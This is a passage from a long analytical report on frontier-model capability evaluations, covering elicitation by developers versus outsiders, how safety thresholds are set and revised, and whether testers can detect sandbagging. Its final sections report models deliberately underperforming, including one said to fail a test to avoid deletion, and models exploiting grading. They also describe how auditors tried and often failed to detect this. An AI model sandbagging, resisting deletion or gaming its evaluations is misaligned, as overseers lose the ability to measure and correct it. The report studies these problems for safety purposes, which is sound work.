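In March 2024, METR tested successive versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 on 195 tasks, such as repairing a server or building a simple web service. A version that OpenAI had not yet trained to follow instructions completed 5% of them. The June 2023 version completed 30% with much the same scaffold. METR then tried to improve the scaffold by adding tools, rewriting prompts and training a second model to pick the best of eight possible actions at each step. This raised the score to 38%, but the 8-point gain was not statistically significant.

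These figures come from an uneven comparison, which may exaggerate how much better OpenAI was at elicitation than METR. METR had spent only a day or two on the raw model, and thought that better prompting would have raised the model's score and shrunk the gap. It also had no access to GPT-4's weights and could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's public service. OpenAI's improvements were already built into the June 2023 version, so anyone who tested that version benefited from them without knowing how OpenAI had trained it.

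The METR result is more relevant to tests of unfinished models. An outsider who tests an early version will miss whatever the developer adds later, and only the developer knows what further training it plans.

Google's Project Naptime is evidence that outsiders can elicit a model's capabilities well. Meta had published a set of hacking tests called CyberSecEval 2, and no model had done well on them. In one category, the model had to exploit a buffer overflow, a flaw that lets an overlong input spill into neighbouring memory. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo had the best score in that category, at 5%. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, tested the same model with their own system, Naptime, and got 100%. Neither Meta nor Google had built GPT-4 Turbo, so the gain came entirely from people outside OpenAI.

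Meta's prompt gave the model a program's source code and asked for one answer, with no reasoning. Naptime let the model reason at length, browse the code, run Python scripts and watch the program in a debugger. It also allowed many attempts, but these explain only part of the gain. GPT-4 Turbo scored 20% in twenty attempts with Meta's prompt and 71% in a single attempt with Naptime. A small change could also make a large difference. Gemini 1.5 Flash, one of Google's smaller models, scored 26% in twenty attempts with Naptime, then 72% after Glazunov and Brand added a sentence telling it to find a vulnerability and exploit it.

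They drew on their own experience of looking for flaws without AI. The developer of a language model may have less of this security knowledge than an outside specialist.

But a higher score doesn't always mean better elicitation. In another category of Meta's tests, Naptime raised the best score from 24% to 76%, but Glazunov and Brand noticed that some of the programs were easy to crash in an unintended way. When they removed this shortcut, the best score was 58%. Newer tests have the same problem. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) compares scores with and without such shortcuts in five cases. The shortcuts added between 45 and 100 points, and in the most extreme case an empty submission earned full marks.

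Palisade Research, another outside group, raised scores on InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 hacking puzzles at high-school level. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reports a score of 92% with OpenAI's GPT-4o. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) says this took five weeks, and that earlier scores, which it attributes to the same model, reached up to 40%.

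That contrast overstates the gain. According to the 2024 paper, the 40% was the score of an older model, GPT-4, on all 100 puzzles. Turtayev and colleagues dropped 15 that they considered unsolvable in their setup, mostly because those puzzles needed unavailable websites. In their own baseline, which is a fairer comparison, GPT-4o with a plain scaffold solved 30% of the remaining 85 in one attempt and 50% in ten. With the improved scaffold, it solved 92% of the same puzzles in up to five attempts.

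The improvements were ordinary. The model could see everything it had done, had more turns, and got the software packages it kept trying to use. The scaffold also made it write down its reasoning before each action. Turtayev and colleagues worried that OpenAI's models might have seen some of the answers in training, partly because an agent built on the older GPT-3.5 Turbo sometimes gave the answer to a different puzzle when it was stuck. They asked their agent to submit answers without solving anything, and it got nine right. Seven of those may have been easy, and the experiment did not settle whether the models had seen answers in training.

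### Two scores for the same Claude model

RE-Bench is a set of AI research tasks that METR designed. A score of 0 matches the starting solution the model is given, and 1 matches the work of a human expert. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* reports that on four of the tasks, METR got a score of 0.51 from a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Anthropic got 0.21 from the same model. Anthropic's next model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 0.24 when Anthropic tested it. The 0.30 difference between the two testers was therefore ten times the 0.03 difference between the two models in Anthropic's tests.

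But the two testers may not have measured the same thing. In its report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic said that it had modified the tasks and that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, "owing to internal infrastructural differences" that it did not describe. One of the four tasks involves writing a fast routine for a graphics processor, so the hardware could affect the score. Anthropic also reported an average, and a tester who takes the best of several runs will get a higher number from the same model. AI Lab Watch assumes that Anthropic's elicitation was worse, which may well be true, but we can't tell from the published scores how much of the gap that explains.

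A company can know how to elicit a model's abilities, yet the people who run a particular test may not use that knowledge. AI Lab Watch reports that Google DeepMind first gave a model about 0.15 on its only test of AI research, then recalculated the score to allow for several attempts and got about 0.72. Evaluators had already been giving models several attempts for years. Anthropic's October 2024 review had likewise found tests that lacked chain-of-thought prompting.

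### Comparisons from 2026

Developer and outside scores from 2026 for the same model on the same dangerous capability test are hard to find. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) reports that most published scores for leading models come from the developers, and that independent checks follow weeks or months later. Outsiders also tend to write their own tests. For example, OpenAI tested Astra on recently disclosed vulnerabilities, while AISI tested it in the Zero Energy network, and the results have no common scale. McFadyen and colleagues warn against comparing most of their scores with published ones, because they used samples of the tasks and unusually large budgets.

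*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites 2024 research that found third-party scores on ordinary benchmarks were often substantially lower than developers' own, and that developers frequently used non-standard prompts. Developers may understand their models better, but they also have good reason to try hard on benchmarks they use in advertising. A high score on a dangerous capability test brings extra obligations, so developers may try less hard there, deliberately or not.

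Outside evaluators differ greatly in skill. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) identified 18,574 academic papers that evaluated language models between 2022 and April 2026. The typical paper tested a model well behind the best one available at the time. Among the papers on reasoning models whose full text was available, only 21% disclosed whether reasoning was on. Many of these papers come from fields such as medicine, law and education, and their authors were not necessarily trying to find the limit of what a model could do. Evaluators with those habits would need a lot of help from developers, far more than AISI or METR would.

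Outsiders can also use scaffolds that developers have released. *Frontier3DBench* (2026) measures how well models build 3D objects and worlds. Its evaluators ran OpenAI's models in Codex and Anthropic's in Claude Code, the companies' own coding tools for customers. Anyone can therefore use at least part of what these companies have learned about running their models.

More work on a scaffold doesn't guarantee a better score. In a hacking contest that Petrov and Volkov organised in March 2025, one team had spent about 500 hours on its scaffold and another had spent 17. Palisade only gave Claude Code a suitable prompt. All three solved 19 of the 20 puzzles. The extra work seems to have helped in a harder contest a week later, where the 500-hour scaffold solved 20 of 62 puzzles and Palisade's version of Claude Code solved five. Most of these puzzles required the model to interact with other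 machines, which Palisade had not prepared Claude Code to do.

### A protocol for elicitation

AISI has tried to make elicitation more systematic with *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, a checklist for its own researchers with advice on experimental design, sharing results, and the craft of prompts and scaffolds. Elicitation is "part science, part craft", according to the protocol, and a method that works for one model or task often does not transfer to another. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have.

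In the hospital test, a team following the protocol would first measure a baseline, perhaps with a simple prompt and the plain loop, so that it could tell whether a more elaborate scaffold helped. It would also choose a method for analysing the results and test the procedure in a small pilot study.

The team would also have to prevent data leakage, which happens when information about the graded tasks gets into the preparation. If researchers keep adjusting a prompt until the model solves the forty graded tasks, the prompt may contain hints that work only on those tasks. They could avoid this by improving the prompt on a separate development set of perhaps ten tasks and running the graded tasks afterwards. The development tasks have to resemble the graded ones, because a prompt that works well for attacks on websites may be useless for attacks on medical devices, and the model would then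 get a score that understates its ability.

Under the protocol, researchers should find and fix glaring failures, check that the model uses its tools properly, and try every prompting technique that might help. They need to look closely at failed attempts, because the model may have given up after ten minutes or submitted the right password in the wrong format. The contestant who spent 17 hours on a scaffold for Petrov and Volkov's contest did similar work by writing prompts that stopped the model from guessing and made it inspect each puzzle before choosing a strategy.

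AISI's researchers report what failed as well as what worked, in a common format, so that colleagues don't repeat experiments. They also consider how much elicitation different kinds of attackers could do.

A team can follow all of this advice and still miss the best method. If ten prompts fail, the model may be incapable of the task, or an eleventh prompt might have worked. But an outside evaluator could carry out every step of the protocol if they can get the right version of the model.

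### What only the developer has

Access to unreleased versions is the developer's clearest advantage. Anthropic gave AISI two successive versions of Mythos Preview, and McFadyen and colleagues report that the later one was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated networks. If AISI had received only the earlier version, even perfect elicitation might not have revealed what Anthropic's newest model could do. Evaluators also depend on developers for helpful-only models and for fine-tuning with full access to the weights. METR thought such fine-tuning might have produced substantially stronger results than the public fine-tuning service it used.

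The developer also knows how it trained the model. Turtayev and colleagues could not find out how many of the InterCode puzzles were in OpenAI's training data, but OpenAI could have searched it. A developer also knows which tools and formats it trained the model with. Differences in these tools and formats might explain why different scaffolds suited different companies' models in Starace's experiment, although Starace did not test this.

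Internal tools give the developer a smaller advantage than its staff's months of experience with the model, which is harder to copy. For its hacking tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic made a tool that let the model manage several terminal sessions at once. A competent outsider could build something similar after reading Anthropic's description of it.

Most of the other knowledge used in these experiments is general. People who had not built the models raised the models' scores by giving them more tokens, more attempts, room to reason, better tools and clearer prompts. This took time and money, and Naptime also required experience in finding security flaws. Some developers neglected these methods in their own tests.

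Nobody seems to have measured how many points a developer's private experience with its model adds to a score. Measuring this would require giving two equally skilled teams the same model, tasks and budget, but giving only one of them the developer's advice. The existing evidence supports a stronger claim about access to the model than about skill in elicitation.

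## Whether developers set thresholds and read results in their own favour

However well testers elicit a model's abilities, someone has to decide what score is dangerous, and at present that is mostly the developer.

### How a harm becomes a number

A threshold starts as a description of a harm. OpenAI's High level for biology describes a model that could meaningfully help a novice make a known biological threat. OpenAI tests the model on skills a novice would need, such as working out why a laboratory procedure failed, because it can't give novices a real pathogen. It then picks a score on each test to stand for the harm. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its report on that model's safety, explains where four of these scores came from. In each case, OpenAI compared the model with human experts.

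| Test | How OpenAI set the line | Line | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (322 questions) | About the 80th percentile of 36 virologists | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Errors in published lab protocols (108 questions) | 80th percentile of 19 scientists | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge (60 questions) | The experts' most common answers | 80% | 63% | 90% |
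| Errors in unpublished lab protocols (156 questions) | 80th percentile of 12 scientists | 36% | 48% | 63% |

OpenAI could have set these thresholds differently. On the virology test, for example, the average expert scored only 22%, and the best presumably did much better than 31%. OpenAI also had to decide how to score Astra's refusals. On the test of tacit knowledge, which people learn only by doing the work, Astra refused so often that the two ways of scoring lead to opposite conclusions. OpenAI relied on the higher score because a refusal may reflect safety training instead of ignorance. SecureBio, which supplied the virology questions, leaves refusals out of the calculation, and an early version of Astra scored 57.8% by that method.

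When refusals were counted as successes, Astra scored above the line on three of the four tests. As a precaution, OpenAI treated it as High, but added that laboratory studies with human volunteers might change that conclusion. How many of the four tests should be enough is also a matter of judgment.

OpenAI had less information to base a threshold on for the Critical level in biology, which concerns a model that could help an expert create a dangerous new threat or carry out the whole process without people. In one of its new tests, the model receives laboratory measurements for about half of 411 mutations of a human protein and must predict the rest. Perfect predictions score 1, and guessing the average every time scores 0. After internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, OpenAI set the threshold at 0.60, and Astra scored 0.40.

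Nobody knows whether a model becomes dangerous at 0.60, at 0.40 or somewhere else. The protein is not a threat in itself. OpenAI calls the threshold preliminary, says it was difficult to set and expects to revise its thresholds. OpenAI started work on the new tests before it began testing Astra, but it matters a good deal whether it had also set the thresholds by then.

### The arithmetic of choosing late

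Suppose the model in the hospital test is dangerous, and its developer can choose among four reasonable protocols with different tasks, time limits and scaffolds. The model has a 30% chance of scoring below the threshold on each protocol. If the developer commits to one protocol before testing, the chance of wrongly clearing the model is 30%.

If a developer runs all four protocols before choosing one, it needs only one low score. If the model independently has a 70% chance of scoring above the threshold on each protocol, the chance that it does so on all four is 0.7⁴, or 24%, which leaves a 76% chance that at least one will clear the model. Even with two protocols, that chance is 51%.

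This calculation assumes the four results are independent. Four ways of scoring the same 400 attempts would mostly rise and fall together, and if they always agreed, choosing one after seeing the results would make no difference. Real protocols probably fall between these extremes, so the chance of wrongly clearing the model would be between 30% and 76%.

Developers can read results in their own favour without cheating. When a team gets an alarming score, it looks for faults in the test, usually finds some, fixes them and runs the test again. A team that gets a reassuring score has less reason to look. Every correction may be justified, but teams will still stop more often on a low score than on a high one. This is why researchers choose a drug trial's endpoint before they see the results.

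A developer could instead promise to act on the highest of the four scores. The dangerous model would then go undetected only if it scored under the line all four times, which has a probability of 0.3⁴, or less than 1%. But this rule produces more false alarms. A harmless model with a 10% chance of going over the line on each protocol would trigger safeguards 34% of the time. The developer bears the burden of those false alarms, while most of the harm from a missed danger falls on other people.

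### What the 2025 reports left out

Readers can more easily spot a choice the developer made after seeing the results if the developer has stated what result would have changed its verdict. In June 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes AI Lab Watch, looked for such statements in reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and mostly did not find them.

OpenAI had written that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices make known biological threats. Its o3 model matched or beat the human experts on three of four tests and did well on the fourth, where OpenAI thought models were close to scoring too high for the test to distinguish between them. OpenAI did not explain why these results fell short of its High capability threshold. For one of its two main sets of hacking tests, Anthropic reported only that Claude Opus 4 generally did better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on three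 simulated networks, although Sonnet had already passed two of them. Google DeepMind did not name a score that would change its mind either, but Stein-Perlman thought its hacking results were low enough to support its conclusion.

Stein-Perlman also found rules that had changed between models. In its report on Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic said that its version of LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, was saturated and no longer valid for ruling out danger. In its next report, on the Claude 4 models, Anthropic did not mention this and said only that the models were below the threshold.

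Anthropic once planned to give a model ten attempts at each task in its tests of AI research and count one success as a pass. It reasoned that someone could probably improve a model that succeeded 10% of the time. Later it allowed only one attempt. A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt would pass about 65% of the tasks under the old rule and 10% under the new one.

These two changes made it easier for Anthropic to clear its models. But when Google DeepMind recalculated its score to allow for several attempts, the score rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72, a more worrying result. Stein-Perlman calls the post's examples of poor elicitation "cherry-picked", because companies publish too little for a systematic analysis. Those examples include both changes in the number of attempts. According to the post, companies may also have had good reasons for some of the choices they did not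 explain.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) made a more systematic comparison in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* They checked the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, a standard they had helped write for reporting chemical and biological tests. For most tests, two of the three researchers judged the report separately before all three discussed it. They also sent their findings to the companies for comment.

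None of the three reports stated concrete conditions that would have changed the company's conclusion, gave an example question, or fully described the elicitation. Anthropic had published thresholds for individual tests, but not how it would combine the results into a verdict.

Some of the omissions made results hard to interpret. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which it somewhat outperformed. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the others, though the experts had taken a harder version of one test. OpenAI reported that o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59% on a version of SecureBio's virology test where they had to pick one correct answer. SecureBio later found that o3 scored 44% and o1 35% on a harder version where they had to pick every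 correct answer, so the easier version had hidden an improvement. But SecureBio did not publish its recommendation to use the harder version until after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI had not ignored an established standard.

Reed and colleagues chose three of the most detailed reports available in spring 2025 and had the impression that reporting was improving. The Astra report supports this. In it, OpenAI uses the harder virology test and explains how it set its thresholds for biology. OpenAI is less open about a test in which Astra fixed 32 of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research. It says this result is below its threshold for High capability in AI self-improvement, but does not state the threshold when discussing the result.

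### When models outgrow a test

Once models pass a test easily, the developer can no longer use it to argue that they are safe. But a good score on written questions does not prove that a model can help someone make a weapon. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity" in February 2026. Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly. It had supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were unclear, and more powerful models existed by the time such studies finished. Anthropic said it had applied the stronger safeguards in such cases anyway.

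When a developer replaces a saturated test with a harder one, often for good reason, it discards evidence of danger and chooses both the new test and the new threshold. OpenAI is considering retiring two of the four tests in the table, on tacit knowledge and unpublished protocols, because they may be saturated. Astra is above the threshold on both. Without them, it would be above the threshold on one of two tests instead of three of four, which would weaken the case for rating it High. OpenAI kept both tests and the High rating for Astra.

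OpenAI also replaced two of its three tests for Critical biological capabilities. In one of the old tests, the model had to pick which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. OpenAI found that some versions of its models had inferred from a label in the test's software that only one answer was correct. In the same report, OpenAI published Astra's scores on both the old and new tests. Astra scored below the threshold on all of them, so readers can see that the change of tests did not produce this result.

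OpenAI replaced two saturated hacking tests it had used for the High level with harder ones, then concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level. So replacing saturated tests does not always help a developer clear its model, and the risk that it will is much smaller if the developer reports old and new results together.

### How the thresholds have moved

A developer can also change the threshold, or what has to happen when a model reaches it. In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues rated twelve companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the group's best practice on each criterion would have scored 54%, so most could have done much better without inventing anything new.

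These ratings cover companies' written commitments, not their behaviour, but they are relevant here because every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds use words such as "severe" with no stated way to measure them, which makes it hard to prove that a company has broken its own rules. Stelling and colleagues also found that companies had weakened some commitments without a clear explanation, though Anthropic publishes a list of its changes and the reasons for them.

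#### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains that list. The original policy of September 2023 included a sixfold safety margin between current models and a threshold, and it set aside 1% of computing power for elicitation. Anthropic dropped both figures in October 2024, saying that the science of evaluation was too immature to support a precise margin and that detailed rules went out of date. It would instead match the effort it expected from attackers and informally estimate how much further work would improve a model's score. Anthropic also admitted that in one domain it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold margin. It had therefore removed a rule it was not fully following, though its technical reason was fair.

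In the same revision, Anthropic stopped specifying tests in advance. It would now have to argue that a model was far enough from a threshold, using whatever evidence it thought best. It said that fixed tests could miss new dangers or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Anthropic also downgraded its threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help, so that reaching it would lead to more testing instead of automatically requiring stronger safeguards. But it added a threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI research, so not all the changes weakened the policy.

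On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security safeguards tied to one of its thresholds, so that they no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Eight days later it published its report on Claude Opus 4, which it thought might have the dangerous abilities those safeguards were meant for. Anthropic justified the change by saying that the main biological threat came from large numbers of people getting past a model's safeguards, and that the few employees who could steal a model added little to the risk. That may be true, but an explanation deserves more scrutiny when it is published just before a rule takes effect.

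By February 2026 Anthropic was struggling to apply its threshold for automated AI research. It decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". To avoid relying on those assessments alone, it published a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work.

Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the whole policy and no longer promised to bring the risk from its models down to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. It argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. GovAI thought it better for the company to admit such constraints than to retain promises it would not keep. But it worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

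Anthropic has since revised the threshold for automated AI research again. A model now reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates to about double its previous rate, probably because AI is doing the research. In July 2026 Anthropic decided that the threshold is not crossed if AI tools only make up for a slowdown. For example, progress might have fallen to half its old rate without the tools, which bring it back to where it was. The tools would then have doubled the rate compared with what would have happened without them, but progress would be no faster than before.

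Anthropic doesn't count a steady trend because it wants this threshold to catch the start of rapid self-improvement. The distinction makes sense, but by defining the threshold, Anthropic also helps determine when its own policy requires an outside review.

#### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI originally said it would not release a model that presented more than a "medium risk". Fortune (2025) reported that the April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework allowed it to release high-risk models if it had taken suitable steps to reduce the risk. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* added that the company might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of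 severe harm. It also promised to remain more protective than the competitor. These conditions limit OpenAI's freedom, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

The revision also removed persuasion from the dangers the framework tracks. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion by other means, such as restricting the use of its models in political campaigns. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objected that the old Critical level for persuasion described something society could not handle even with warning. Removing a category gives a developer more discretion than raising a threshold, because the framework then no longer requires a verdict on that danger.

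On August 18, 2026, eleven days after announcing that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI said it would change the framework again. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the existing approach was too narrow because models had become risky to train and test as well as to release. OpenAI described stricter measures, including more monitoring and better isolation from the internet, but until it publishes the new framework, outsiders cannot tell whether the thresholds will also be stricter.

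Some of Google DeepMind's changes have been in the cautious direction. In September 2025, it said it had sharpened the definitions of its critical capability levels to identify the threats that needed the strictest treatment (Google DeepMind, 2025). In April 2026, it added a lower tier, tracked capability levels, to start assessing and reducing some risks earlier. It also raised its security standard for models that people might misuse.

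Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter post by a member of GovAI's team, welcomed these changes but found the new tier vague. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the lower level covers "significant" harm and the higher level "severe" harm, but the framework does not explain the difference. The extra tier makes the framework stricter on paper, but it also gives Google DeepMind another threshold to interpret.

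### When a frightening result helps sell a model

Alarming evaluation results can benefit a developer because they can be good publicity, as Leicht points out in *The AI Eval Political Economy*. A model that can break into computers must be good at programming, and one that can scheme must be able to plan. If a company is telling investors that it is close to building human-level AI, it benefits when an evaluator says its model is worryingly capable. The company can encourage such findings by choosing which evaluators get access and which results to feature in its reports. Evaluators also have a reason to look for dramatic results, which get more attention from the press and the public.

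If this incentive is strong, we should give a developer less credit for reporting that its own model is dangerous. OpenAI released Astra two days after announcing that the model had reached the Critical level, and described it as the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed. Some customers may have seen the rating as a reason to use the model.

But the rating also slowed OpenAI's work and made it more expensive. Eleven days after it first warned about Astra, OpenAI reported that a significant number of jobs were still paused. It estimated that its new monitoring system added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitored. OpenAI also delayed parts of Astra's development and release. A security incident involving another of its models contributed to some of these measures. OpenAI could have had much of the publicity without these delays and expenses by publishing Astra's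 hacking scores and rating it High.

Leicht was writing when evaluation results rarely affected whether a company released a model, so a frightening result was nearly free advertising. When crossing a threshold has consequences, the most profitable result may be one that makes a model look extremely capable but falls just short of the threshold. OpenAI's 2025 statement that its models were "on the cusp" of a dangerous ability fits this description, but it also fits an honest report about models that were close.

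Leicht also notes that people can read the same result in opposite ways. If a model behaves dangerously after a tester has told it to pursue a goal at all costs, people who were already worried will see proof of danger, and sceptics will say the tester prompted it. A developer can use either reading, stressing the model's skill to investors and the artificial conditions to regulators.

### Whether discretion has become bias

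Developers have a great deal of discretion. To show bias, a critic would need evidence that they use it to lower the assessed danger more often than to raise it, by a margin that honest corrections can't explain. The published examples can't settle this because nobody knows how many choices each company made. We know about Google DeepMind's recalculation because both scores became public. If a developer had tried four protocols and reported only the lowest score, outsiders would have no other score to compare it with. Critics also have less reason to write about a choice that made a company look worse than it had to.

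Better records would help outsiders check whether developers favour themselves. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers publish in advance a set of results that would indicate a substantially higher risk than expected. The list would not bind developers, so they could still change their minds. If they also kept a dated log of every protocol they ran, an outsider could count how often a change came after the results and whether it made the verdict more or less favourable to the developer. This would require little extra testing and no secret questions, and an honest developer could use the log to show that its corrections did not all favour it.

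A log would not settle where the threshold should be. Two careful people could look at Astra's score of 0.40 on the protein test and disagree about whether a threshold of 0.60 was too high, without either being biased, because they might differ about how much risk the public should bear in exchange for a useful model. Anthropic's own policy says the best arrangement is probably for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems, and whether that case is good enough.

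## Whether outsiders can tell weak elicitation from real inability

Third parties who judge a developer's case for safety will often have to decide what a low score means. Suppose the model in the hospital test solves only eight of the forty tasks, and its developer concludes that criminals could not use it to hold a hospital to ransom. The model may be unable to do the other 32. The testers may have tried their best but missed a prompt or tool that would have helped. The developer may have known how to get a higher score and chosen not to spend the time or money. Or the model may have been sandbagging, deliberately failing tasks it could have solved.

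All four causes can produce the same transcript, the record of what the model wrote and did. For example, a model tries a few passwords, finds no way into the network and gives up. It could have done this because it had no better ideas, because its scaffold had lost its notes, because it had one hour when its developer knew it needed six, or because it was pretending to be stuck.

| Cause of the low score | Effect of better elicitation | Where an outsider might find evidence |
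|---|---|---|
| Real inability | Little or none, unless the model learns the skill in the process | Repeated failure by several skilled teams |
| Honest under-elicitation | The score rises | A better result from another team |
| Effort the developer chose not to spend | The score rises | The developer's records and staff |
| Sandbagging by the model | The score may rise, especially if testers train the model | The model's reasoning and internal activity |

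If a second team gets a much higher score, inability probably did not cause the first team's low score, but any of the other three causes could have. Honest under-elicitation and withheld effort differ only in what the developer's staff knew at the time, so no test of the model can tell them apart. A criminal who finds the better prompt is equally dangerous in both cases, but the remedy depends on the cause. Honest testers need more skill or time, while a developer that held back needs a stricter rule.

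Sandbagging is the least familiar of these causes. According to a summary by the law firm CMS, *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), AISI had found that models could sometimes sandbag when prompted, but had no evidence of models attempting it spontaneously. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, describes a more worrying case in *Evaluation Awareness*. A model worked out all the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had instructed it to preserve itself.

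Testers can't settle the matter by asking the model. In *Did you lie?* (2026), researchers asked 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging to several ordinary models that hadn't been trained to sandbag. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, falsely admitted to sandbagging in three answers, and a smaller Llama model did so in six. Three other ordinary models made no false admissions.

### The auditing game

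To find out whether testers can recognise sandbagging, someone has to give them models and know which ones are sandbagging. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) did this in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a project by AISI, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team prepared five models and trained two of them to do worse on some tests than they could. Each of those two had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on at least one test when the red team unlocked its full ability. The other three were honest, but the red team could give any of the five models odd, harmless habits.

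A blue team then received the models and their results on tests of reasoning, programming, science, hacking and noughts and crosses. It had to estimate how likely each model was to be sandbagging, and on which tests, without knowing how the red team had trained the models. It could compare them with a weaker model that it knew was not sandbagging.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. It read transcripts, tried different prompts and used probes, which are simple detectors for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly, while tossing a coin for each would have averaged 2.5. It suspected all three honest models and missed one of the sandbaggers, Cedar, writing that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

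One of the honest models was a copy of the weak comparison model, padded to look larger. The blue team thought there was a 95% chance it was sandbagging, because they had expected it to do better than the comparison model and it didn't. Outsiders who test a real model have the same difficulty. Whether a score looks too low depends on what they expected, and the developer usually has a better idea of what to expect.

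The team had also hoped that a good prompt would help sandbaggers more than honest models. But Cedar gained less from prompting than some honest models did, and seemingly irrelevant prompts (the team's collection included Bible verses) sometimes raised honest models' scores. The probes did point to Cedar, but they also reacted to harmless habits in other models, and the team did not rely on them.

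In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. For each task it tried, it chose one correct solution by a stronger model and trained on that alone. Cedar's scores rose sharply, and the team recognised it as a sandbagger. The team also stopped suspecting one of the honest models, but it still suspected the other two, and it wrongly decided that Oak, the second sandbagger, was honest after all. It classified two of the five models correctly.

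Oak underperformed only on the hacking test, which the blue team ran out of time to train it on. Taylor and colleagues did that training after the game, and a single demonstration raised Oak's score by about 35 points. Training Oak on other kinds of task had not helped with hacking, so testers may need a demonstration for each kind of task they care about.

A single demonstration restored full performance in both sandbaggers, but it also raised some honest models' scores. One gained 10 points on the science questions, as much as the smallest gap that counted as sandbagging. At noughts and crosses, most models learned to win nearly every game because their opponent always replied in the same way, so they could repeat the moves they had seen. Even Oak's gain was misleading. Oak scored only 13 points higher when the red team unlocked its full ability, so training had apparently taught it something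 as well.

These extra gains matter a lot to testers who want to accuse a model of sandbagging, but less to testers who want to know how dangerous it could be, since they can use the higher score without deciding why it rose. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. They recommend that developers train their models on demonstrations of the kind of task being graded, which would also correct honest under-elicitation.

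The experiment can't give a detection rate, since it had only one blue team and ten models, five of them from an easier practice game. In the practice game, the blue team caught one of the two sandbaggers by reading transcripts, became moderately suspicious of the other and accused no honest model. Both sandbaggers in the main game came from the same original model. The red team had also trained them directly to underperform, so they did not need to reason about how to do it. A model that had to plan its sandbagging might reveal the plan in its reasoning, but it might also resist the training that worked on Cedar and Oak.

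### Training works better than prompting

Earlier experiments had also found that training could bring out abilities when prompting could not. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt and colleagues studied models that showed certain abilities only when a prompt contained a password. Testers who did not know the password would be very unlikely to find a prompt that worked. But fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often recovered the abilities, even when the demonstrations covered only part of the subject. When the researchers had no demonstrations but could judge the answers, they used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. This often worked too, though less reliably.

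For *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues built models that resisted elicitation more strongly than earlier ones. According to Taylor and colleagues' summary, fine-tuning could still bring out hidden abilities, but steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it runs, failed on the more resistant models.

Training models not to refuse harmful requests does not always reveal hidden abilities. It did in some earlier studies, but in the auditing game it stopped the refusals without improving either sandbagger's scores. A helpful-only model could therefore still be sandbagging.

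Someone also has to supply the demonstrations. The blue team took them from a stronger model, but a developer testing its best model may not have a stronger one. A correct demonstration of how to attack a hospital would also be useful to a criminal. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers trained a capable model to sandbag on problems in mathematics, science and programming, then tried to recover its ability with help from weaker models.

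When the teacher was only moderately weaker than the model, fine-tuning on the teacher's demonstrations recovered nearly all of the model's performance. When the teacher was much weaker, the researchers had to add reinforcement learning, which recovered the remaining performance after the demonstrations had stopped the sandbagging. Reinforcement learning alone almost always taught the model to exploit the grading instead of doing the work.

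All of this depended on the model being unable to tell training from deployment. A model that could tell the difference could perform well in training and go back to sandbagging afterwards. Testers have the same problem with a model that can recognise a graded test.

### Sorting the failures

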